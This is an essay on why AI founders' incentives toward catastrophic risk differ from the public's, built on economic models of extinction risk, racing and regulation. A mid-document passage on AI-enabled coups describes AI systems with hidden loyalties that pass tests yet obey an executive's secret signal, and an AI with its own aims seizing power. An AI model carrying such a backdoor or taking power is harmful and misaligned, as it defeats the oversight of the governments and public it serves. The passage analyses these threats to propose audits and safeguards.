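Suppose the founder has an 80 percent chance of reaching his shelter in time, and the shelter has a 50 percent chance of suiting the disaster that happens. If both happen, the shelter saves him half of what he would otherwise lose. On average, it saves 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of his loss, which cuts H from 10 to 8. The table shows how this and other levels of protection affect the threshold.

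| Person | Gain B | Loss H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen without a shelter | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Citizen with a shelter that saves 20% | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Founder without a shelter | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Founder with a shelter that saves 20% | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Founder with a shelter that saves 50% | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Founder with a shelter that saves 90% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The 20 percent shelter changes the founder's decision only if the probability of failure is between 50 and 56 percent. **Giving a citizen the founder's gain raises the threshold from 9 to 50 percent, while giving the citizen a shelter raises it only from 9 to 11 percent.**

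A person benefits from going ahead as long as the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), are below the ratio of gain to loss, B / H. If the gain is ten times larger, the person can accept odds ten times higher. A shelter would have to remove 90 percent of the loss to have the same effect. A real shelter might come close to that in a short disaster with plenty of warning, such as a two-week power cut. That seems very unlikely in a long disaster, when the owner would also lose friends, business partners and most of what he used to spend money on.

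Billionaires' bunkers may therefore affect their incentives less than their other assets do. Zuckerberg's financial reasons for building AI, for example, would hardly change if he had no shelter. But the table applies only if a founder estimates his protection correctly. A founder who wrongly believed that his shelter would prevent 90 percent of his loss would act on a threshold of 91 percent, and would not learn of his mistake until after the disaster.

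A shelter also need not create moral hazard, because it can reduce the founder's loss without shifting it to anyone else. But when protection is scarce, buying it can increase other people's losses, as when a founder outbids a hospital for the last available generator and leaves its patients worse off. Curran's escape routes work this way, and their owners may push risks onto poorer people without intending to.

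### When the public's loss is someone's gain

In every case so far, the founder would prefer the disaster not to happen. That may not be true if AI lets a few people take control of a country. The public would lose its say over how it is governed, and that power would go to whoever took control.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how people could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the necessary skills, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to stage such a coup, and they think it could happen even in established democracies.

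*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research, points out that even dictators need other people to keep them in power. An army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse to take part. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed only the leader, people's refusal might no longer matter.

An insider could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. Suppose a company sells a government software to run its military drones. The software could pass every ordinary test and still be built to obey one of the company's executives when he gives a certain signal. Alternatively, a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power step by step until nobody could stop them.

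The researchers' scenarios are hypothetical and depend on AI that is better than the best experts at the relevant skills. They show why the acceptable-risk threshold can give the wrong answer for this kind of harm, but not that any AI executive plans a coup or would want one.

Suppose that a founder gains 10 from a project if it goes well for everyone, and 20 if it ends in a coup that puts him in control of the country. His expected gain is 10.5 if the probability of a coup is 5 percent, and 12 if it is 20 percent. He benefits at any probability, and he benefits more as the danger to the public grows. A citizen who gains 1 from the good outcome and loses 10 in a coup does worse as the probability of a coup rises.

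This reversal depends on the founder being the one who takes power. If a rival, a general or the president seized it instead, he could lose his company and perhaps his freedom. If he would gain 20 by winning and lose 10 if someone else won, he would need more than a one-in-three chance of winning to expect any gain from a coup. If one of a company's seven leaders took power and the other six lost, with each equally likely to win, each could expect to lose 5.7, which would give them all a selfish reason to watch one another closely.

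Even somewho seized power with AI might not keep it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to carry it out and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself. This is one reader's opinion, but the difficulty is real, because a leader who replaced his soldiers with AI to avoid depending on them would depend on the AI instead.

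Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, have their systems checked for secret loyalties and share their most capable models with several other parties. They also want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. These measures would weaken the incentive to try to seize power by making it harder for any one person to succeed. But a company's leaders could undermine the checks if they chose who carried them out and who saw the results.

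## Extinction: an equal loss set against unequal gains

The simplest objection to the whole argument is that human extinction would kill AI executives too. A banker can keep his bonuses after his bank collapses, and a founder with a generator can wait out a power cut, but a fortune would be useless if everyone were dead. Executives who thought a system might kill everyone would therefore seem to have the best possible reason not to release it.

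The objection is correct that extinction would be as total a loss for a founder as for a nurse or a schoolchild. But the level of risk a person finds acceptable also depends on what they stand to gain, and potential gains differ enormously between people.

### A 1 percent chance of killing everyone

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace replied to the objection by arguing that people can strongly want humanity to survive and still gamble with its survival, because most of the loss would fall on others.

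In her example, someone must decide whether to release the largest AI model so far or try to cancel the project. They believe that models become a threat to humanity at some unknown size, and they think there is a 1 percent chance that this model has reached it. Canceling the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, so they release the model.

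Someone who valued humanity's future at 1,000 careers would stop, because their expected loss would be ten careers. So the example shows only that a person who cares about humanity might press ahead. Grace adds that the reason to stop is even weaker if the person expects others to release such a model anyway.

Altman mentioned both the loss and the gains in 2015, when he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that in the meantime "there will be great companies", according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*. He then announced that he had funded an AI safety research venture, OpenAI. The remark is eleven years old, so it is weak evidence of what he would do with a dangerous system today.

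Grace's example doesn't include a separate dollar value for the person's own life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) provides one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. American regulators value an average life at about $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, a purely selfish person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. A senior AI researcher could easily lose more than that by stopping a project. Together, some 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion to avoid the same risk, but the researcher doesn't have to compensate them for exposing them to it.

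The same gap appears when a founder decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. A founder who values his own life at $20 billion, or 2,000 times the official figure, would pay $20 million for it. If he owns 1 percent of the company, he bears 1 percent of the cost, so he would want the company to spend up to $2 billion. Fear of death can therefore make a selfish founder quite careful, but he would still reject the precaution if it cost the company $3 billion, even though it would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans.

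Jones finds that people should spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction even if they care only about themselves. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk of at most 2 percent, which is below the 5 or 10 percent that AI researchers typically guess. The best level of spending averaged about 8 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in roughly two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly when the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Jones ended his slides for an August 2025 talk by asking how to get AI companies to take account of the harm that extinction would do to everyone else.

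*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works through the problem for two competing companies. A launch costs *I* and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, each company loses *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, the leading company launches once the prize is worth

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

A social planner would count both companies' losses, which replaces *D* with 2*D*. If *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and π is 90 percent, the company launches for a prize of 2.2, while the planner would require 3.3. So a company can count its own destruction in full and still launch too early. The planner in this model counts only the two companies. Adding the public's losses would increase the required prize further unless the public also shared in the prize.

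### How much risk faster growth would justify

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. (A journal published it in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.) In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Another year is worthwhile as long as

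v(c) < g / δ.

Here *c* is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at around $250,000, so v is about 6.

Suppose growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent. Jones says he made up the risk figure. Another year of AI raises the average American's consumption by $4,000 a year from then on. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, each worth $250,000, for an expected loss of $2,500 a year. The gain is larger, so society should go ahead. If the risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year, and society should never switch the AI on.

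Even at 1 percent, society should stop eventually, because as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another 10 percent of consumption. How soon it should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 adds as much as going from $4 million to $8 million. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

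| γ | What each doubling adds | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much as the last | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 2, welfare also has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today. With log utility there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values of γ above 1. The 33 percent result is therefore the hardest to defend as a guide for society.

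Some founders may be less risk averse than the public. Jones asks in his slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", and he told SIEPR that they may be more willing than the average person to take such gambles. If founders had a γ of 1 and the public had a γ of 2, founders would accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent and the public would accept 4 percent, even if both had the same income and growth. This is a conjecture, and Jones does not measure any founder's γ.

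The size of the population makes no difference to Jones's rule, because everyone shares the growth and everyone dies if the AI goes wrong. If people shared the gains from AI equally and had the same income and tastes, a selfish founder would stop at the same point as everyone else. "They would die too" would then be a complete answer to the argument. Grace is right that most of the loss falls on others, but this distorts the decision only because others do not get a matching share of the gain.

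### Why wealth should make executives more careful

Founders are already much richer than the public, and by Jones's rule this should make them more cautious. Someone who consumes 100 times the American average, or $4 million a year, has a v of 10.6 under log utility, instead of 6. When growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, g / δ is 10, so this person refuses a gamble that the average American accepts.

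Jones also concludes, in general terms, that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher consumption. But he assumes the same growth rate for everyone, whereas an executive with shares in an AI company might gain much faster than the public. The table below uses Jones's rule, but not his calculations, to show the highest yearly extinction risk that different people would accept.

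| Person's consumption | γ = 1, growing 10% a year | γ = 1, growing 50% a year | γ = 2, growing 10% a year | γ = 2, growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 1.9% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Average | 1.7% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 100 times the average | 0.94% | 4.7% | 0.014% | 0.07% |

With log utility, an executive whose consumption grows by 50 percent a year accepts a yearly risk of up to 4.7 percent, while the average person, whose consumption grows by 10 percent, accepts up to 1.7 percent. The executive's faster growth more than offsets the caution that comes with wealth. When γ is 2, he accepts only 0.07 percent, because his faster growth falls far short of offsetting that caution. His consumption would have to grow more than 100 times as fast as the average person's before he accepted as much risk as the average person does.

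Even 50 percent may be too high, because the rule applies to consumption, not share prices. A founder whose fortune rises from $20 billion to $30 billion may not consume any more than before.

The hypothetical founder with a 50 percent threshold, who had 10 to gain and 10 to lose, therefore looks unrealistic in the case of extinction if he gains only money. His gain would have to be worth as much as the rest of his life. With log utility, a founder who already consumes 100 times the average would need about 40,000 times his current consumption. With γ = 2, no amount would be enough. A selfish founder who accepts a large risk of extinction must either have unusual tastes or want something that money can't buy.

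People with little money could want more risk than the executive does, provided they share in the growth. But Jones's model is a poor guide to what the world's poorest people would accept. With γ at 2, a year of life lived on about $5,700, a seventh of average American consumption, would be worth nothing, yet hundreds of millions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Jones notes an argument that a year of life should never be worth less than a year's consumption, since people would give up their consumption to stay alive.

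### Longer life as a reason to take the risk

AI might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones treats longer life differently from extra consumption because longer life is measured in the same units as the loss. For an individual, a lower chance of dying of cancer can directly offset a higher chance of dying because of AI.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100. With AI, growth is 10 percent, and the death rate may also halve, raising life expectancy to 200. The table shows the highest one-off risk that a person would accept if γ is 2. The figures for the average American are Jones's, and the others come from applying his formula to a richer person.

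| Person's consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.9% | 29% |
| 100 times the average | 0.05% | 25% |

Longer life raises the highest acceptable extinction risk far more than money does. If AI made the average American infinitely rich but did not extend their life, that risk would rise only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. The effect is even stronger for the rich, who already have almost everything money can buy but, in the model, still expect to die at about the same age as everyone else.

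A wealthy founder may therefore have almost no selfish reason to risk extinction for money, but a strong one to risk it for a longer life. Whether this puts him in conflict with the public depends on who gets the treatments. If everyone got them, the founder would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction and the average person would accept a similar risk, 29 percent. If only the founder got them, he would still accept 25 percent, but the average person would accept at most 4.9 percent.

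The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher numbers. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Everyone alive will die eventually, and about 170,000 people do so every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

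(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends on a huge extension of life and on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years by 3 percent a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit would be 44 percent even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which the simple formula treats as a fair bet.

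People can also wait for a safer system, and here their age matters. In Bostrom's model, the delay that maximises a person's life expectancy is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

The initial risk is *p*, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The person's yearly risk of dying from other causes is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives the following results for people with different life expectancies.

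| Years left without superintelligence | Best delay | Extinction risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13 years | 13% |
| 40 | 9 years | 19% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |

A selfish person with ten years left to live would accept almost four times as much risk as someone with 60, because an old person who waits for the danger to fall may miss the benefits altogether, while a young person has time to wait. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Most AI founders are wealthy, and a healthy, middle-aged founder has decades left, so on these grounds he should be more patient than many members of the public, though an elderly investor with a controlling stake might not be.

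Self-interest of this kind does not always predict what people want. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says he is 58, so he can expect fewer remaining years than most people alive today, yet he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. But he also fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, so his view may depend more on how dangerous he thinks AI is than on his age.

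### Status, legacy and future generations

Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he leaves this out of his models. Glory may matter more than profit to a founder who is already rich, since his wealth does not make glory less valuable to him. Altman, for instance, says he wants to leave a mark.

Suppose a founder with 40 years left would give up five of them to be remembered as the person who built the first superintelligence. Success would then be worth an eighth of his remaining life to him, and he would accept up to an 11 percent risk of extinction to pursue it. In Jones's model with γ at 2, someone this rich would accept less than a 0.1 percent risk for any amount of money. The five years is invented, and nobody has measured what founders would give up. But even a moderate desire for glory could outweigh a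 founder's whole financial gain, and the public would get none of the glory.

A social planner would also give glory very little weight. Only one person can be first, so a founder who wins glory mostly takes it from a rival. Extinction would destroy his glory too, because nobody would be left to remember him. If the founder is already famous and values that fame as much as five more years of life, he has the equivalent of 45 years to lose, but his threshold falls only from 11 to 10 percent.

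Caring about future generations lowers the threshold much further, because humanity could survive far longer than the few decades an individual is likely to have left. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) illustrates the difference. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year from other causes, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if people wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 percent. A selfish person with 40 years left would launch when the risk is still about 19 percent.

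Binder warns that, because of this gap, publishing a new safety technique could increase the risk of extinction. If the technique cut the risk from 25 to 15 percent, the selfish person would launch immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brought infinite consumption but no extra years of life, giving the future more weight would reduce the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 30 to 91 percent, because so many future people would live longer. The second result comes from adding up everyone's welfare across a growing population, and someone who mainly wants humanity to continue would have no reason to accept it. Jones also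 acknowledges that in his models, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse, so they would accept less risk.

People disagree about how much the living care about the distant future. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that people want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed, but replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He added that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people. Another commenter took falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that most people care little about posterity. Bostrom argued that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived. A critic answered that nuclear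 waste policies are meant to contain the waste for hundreds of years, and Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on the current population.

None of this evidence compares AI founders with the public. If founders care more about humanity's future than most people do, they should accept less risk, unless they believe their own AI is the best way to protect that future.

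## Why rivals may press on when all would lose

A founder who fears a disaster can stop only his own project. If he believes a rival will launch an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping means giving up the potential rewards without becoming any safer. Competition can therefore keep the threat of a shared loss from restraining companies, even when all of them would prefer that nobody launched.

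### How a close race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build a world-changing AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster destroys the prize for everyone.

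The result depends on the leading team's head start, Δ, and on the teams' enmity, *e*, which is 1 if losing to a rival would be as bad as a disaster and 0 if losing would be as good as winning. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a head start of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The runner-up could still overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, but that would give it only about a 0.2 chance of an outcome worth 1. Losing to the safer leader gives it a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

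Extra competitors make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the gap between the top two teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

In that model, teams cut safety to win. David Tan, a finance researcher, asked in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* how large a prize must be before a company launches. He found that in a race, the required prize may not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

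As before, a launch costs *I* and is safe with probability π, and each company loses *D* if it fails. The winner's prize is *V*, and its rival gets nothing. On average, the two companies receive:

- the one that launches: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the one that waits: −(1 − π)D

A company that expects its rival to launch compares these two amounts. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels, and launching is better whenever

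V > I / π.

Suppose that *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and π is 80 percent. The company then launches for any prize above 1.25. If the prize is 3, it expects to lose 2.6 by launching and 4 by letting its rival launch, so it launches. Both companies would have been better off if neither had launched, because each would then have lost nothing.

The table compares this with what other decision-makers would require.

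| Decision-maker | Formula | Smallest prize that justifies a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Company that expects its rival to launch | I / π | 1.25 |
| Company with no rival | (I + (1 − π)D) / π | 6.25 |
| Planner for both companies | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 11.25 |
| Planner who also counts outsiders' loss of 200 | (I + (1 − π)(2D + 200)) / π | 61.25 |

The last row extends Tan's model to people outside the two companies, on the assumption that these outsiders get none of the prize. If outsiders gained as much from a safe system as the winner did, that row's figure would fall to about 31. The racing figure would still be 1.25, because the company ignores outsiders' gains as well as their losses.

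Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 6.25 the "suicide region", because companies in it launch even though they expect to lose. A worse disaster widens the range. If *D* were 200, a company with no rival would wait for a prize of 51.25, but a company in a race would still launch at 1.25. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race on its own. The accident would have to frighten governments into changing what companies gain or lose by launching.

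Tan assumes that both companies would lose the same amount in a disaster, but the losses cancel out even if the amounts differ. Each company compares its own loss if it launches with its own loss if its rival does. A founder whose shelter cuts his loss from 20 to 10 has 10 on both sides of the comparison, so in a race like this one the shelter doesn't change his decision, and he still launches at 1.25.

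A loss that hits only the company that launched would not cancel out. After a survivable accident, customers might leave that company for its rival. The argument that losses cancel out is therefore strongest for extinction, which would hit both companies equally, and weakest for an accident that ruins only one of them.

### Making the launcher pay, or sharing the prize

A government could create such a one-sided loss by penalizing whoever launches an unsafe system. In the example, a penalty of 40, twice each company's loss from the disaster, raises the racing figure from 1.25 to 11.25, the figure for a planner who counts both companies. Raising it to 61.25 would take a penalty of 240.

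Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes that companies deposit the money beforehand. A company would forfeit its deposit if it launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. He admits that no company or government could afford a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller one would still help.

The deposit may not need to be that large. Under Tan's formula, a company pays the penalty only when its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time in the example. It would lose his proposed deposit on every uncertified launch, so a deposit of 8 would deter such launches as well as a penalty of 40 would. The scheme would then depend on reliable certification, since a company that obtained a certificate for a dangerous system would pay nothing.

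Another way to slow the race is to make losing it less costly. If the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, a company launches when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The follower's share counts twice because it takes money from the winner and gives it to the loser. A share of 44 percent raises the racing figure to 11.25, and 49 percent raises it to 61.25. If the winner instead gave 44 percent to a charity that neither company cared about, the figure would rise only to 2.25, because coming second would be as bad as before.

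Charity works better if the rivals care about it. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Their version of the race can be run with the same head start of 0.2 and enmity of 1. If the companies pledge 80 percent of the prize to causes they value as highly as winning it themselves, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 1, and the risk of disaster disappears. If they value the causes less, so that a donation is 40 percent as bad for them as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.68.

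Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by joining an agreement to give away part of any extremely large profits, especially in dangerous races, provided all their rivals joined too. But a company that had just built the world's most powerful technology might be able to break its promise. OpenAI's old limit on investors' profits was a partial version of such a commitment, and the company removed it before anyone had won the race.

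### Whether the rival would launch anyway

The figure of 1.25 applies if a company is certain that its rival will launch even if the company itself waits. If the company instead puts that probability at *r*, its expected loss from waiting is 4 × r, and it launches when the prize exceeds (5 − 4r) / 0.8. This threshold is 1.75 if a launch by the rival is 90 percent likely, 3.75 if it is 50 percent likely, and 6.25 if the rival will never launch.

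For a prize of 3, a company should launch only if it thinks its rival is more than 65 percent likely to launch. Two companies facing the same technology and the same danger will therefore both try to launch if each expects the other to, but both wait if each trusts the other to wait.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examined this kind of trust between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses careful or accelerated development. One of them will build AGI whatever they choose. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, the expected harm from a riskier system. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. Mutual restraint is stable when

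(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 0 and *x* is 30 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 2. If *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever its rival does and both end up worse off than if they had held back. If *c* is 3, the best choice depends on the rival, as the table of one country's payoffs shows.

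| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Accelerated | 4 | 2 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or accelerates, so neither gains by breaking an agreement to be careful. If the rival accelerates, both figures in the last column already include the loss of 3, so the loss cancels out when the country compares them, as it does in Tan's argument. Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues on how to respond to a rival who is already racing, but he treats the rival's acceleration as the default, while they allow each country to choose before the race begins.

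A large shared loss therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Each side needs to know that the other also fears the disaster, and to be able to check that the other is keeping its word. According to Abraham and colleagues, restraint is also easier when careful development earns good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Tan agrees that inspections could calm a race in its early stages. Near the end they could intensify it, because a company that learns its rival is about to launch might rush out an unsafe system first.

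Researchers disagree about which game best describes the rivalry between the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the loser. In Tan's example, the racing figure would double to 2.5 if the follower could still expect a quarter of the prize.

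*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, gives a simple formula for how likely disaster must be before restraint becomes stable between two rivals who would otherwise build nothing. The probability must exceed the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

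This is the same formula as the acceptable-risk threshold, B / (B + H), so unequal gains matter again once rivals can trust each other. A founder with 10 to gain and 10 to lose has a selfish reason to keep an agreement only if the risk is above 50 percent, while a citizen with 1 to gain would want him to keep it even at a 10 percent risk. A commenter on the post pointed out that a decision-maker who hopes AI will save him from ageing could value winning very highly, which would make him even harder to hold to an agreement.

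Even a perfect agreement between companies would protect the public only in part. In Tan's example, two companies that trusted each other and maximised their combined profit would wait for a prize of 11.25 instead of 1.25. **Ending the race would remove the companies' reason to ignore their own losses, but it would give them no reason to count the 200 that outsiders could lose.**

### Believing oneself the safer developer

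A founder may think that a disaster is less likely if his company launches than if a rival does. The losses then no longer cancel, but the difference is a further reason to race. If the company's chance of a safe launch is π₁ and it puts its rival's at π₂, it launches when

V > (I − D × (π₁ − π₂)) / π₁.

Suppose a company believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. In its view, launching first lowers the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points. With *D* at 20, that reduction is worth 1 to the company, which covers the cost of the launch, so it would launch even if there were no prize. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

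The premium grows with the size of the disaster. If *D* were 200, an advantage of half a percentage point would be enough. The people who fear AI most can therefore have the strongest reason to build it first, if they are sure someone else will otherwise. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse.

Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have each presented their company as a safer or better alternative to someone else's AI. These statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a company that wanted only profits would also have good reason to make the same claim.

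### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push companies towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build it into their products. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency responsible would lose some of its reputation or be fined. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

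An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand at its competitors' expense. Suppose two agencies offer fairly similar trips and each earns a profit of 100. With illustrative numbers in Tsoy's formula, an agency that cuts its cost per trip by a fifth through safer AI raises its own profit to about 160, while the other's falls to about 87. The first agency would pay up to about 60 for the improvement, although the two together gain less than 50. Tsoy finds that firms like these generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they are trying to win customers from one another.

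The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it pays for the training first and then negotiates its fee with each agency, which keeps part of the benefit. The provider may therefore invest too little, even though its training makes every agency's chatbot safer. In the theoretical model, a legal minimum standard would raise safety, but a strict one would also reduce profits and could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

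Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. His result and Tan's are compatible, because a travel agency's accident harms that agency more than its rivals, while extinction harms everyone. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also resemble Tsoy's provider more than his travel agencies, so even for everyday errors, they may have less market incentive to invest in safety than their customers do.

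### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

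The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge could help in the game that Abraham and colleagues describe, because each side's restraint depends on knowing that the other is worried too.

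On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman agreed, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that any of the companies could in theory have slowed down alone, but that their proposals depended on others doing the same. The obstacles they named were competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump, whose administration did not want to lose America's lead over China.

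Other executives disagreed. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected the case for slowing down; Nvidia would earn less if AI developers ordered fewer chips. In the theory, a single capable company that sees little danger can restart a race, because the others can no longer count on everyone waiting.

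In late September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States still had no new law on the subject, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that asked Congress for binding rules. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes several of his proposals:

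- Companies would assess the risks before each new training run as well as before each release.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block the release of dangerous ones.
- "Embedded evaluators", independent experts with the same access as employees, would work inside each company and check that it follows the rules, much as some bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

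Embedded evaluators would address the trust problem most directly, because companies could hold back with more confidence if an outsider could see what their rivals were doing. The waiting period would limit how quickly a company could turn a small lead into a large one.

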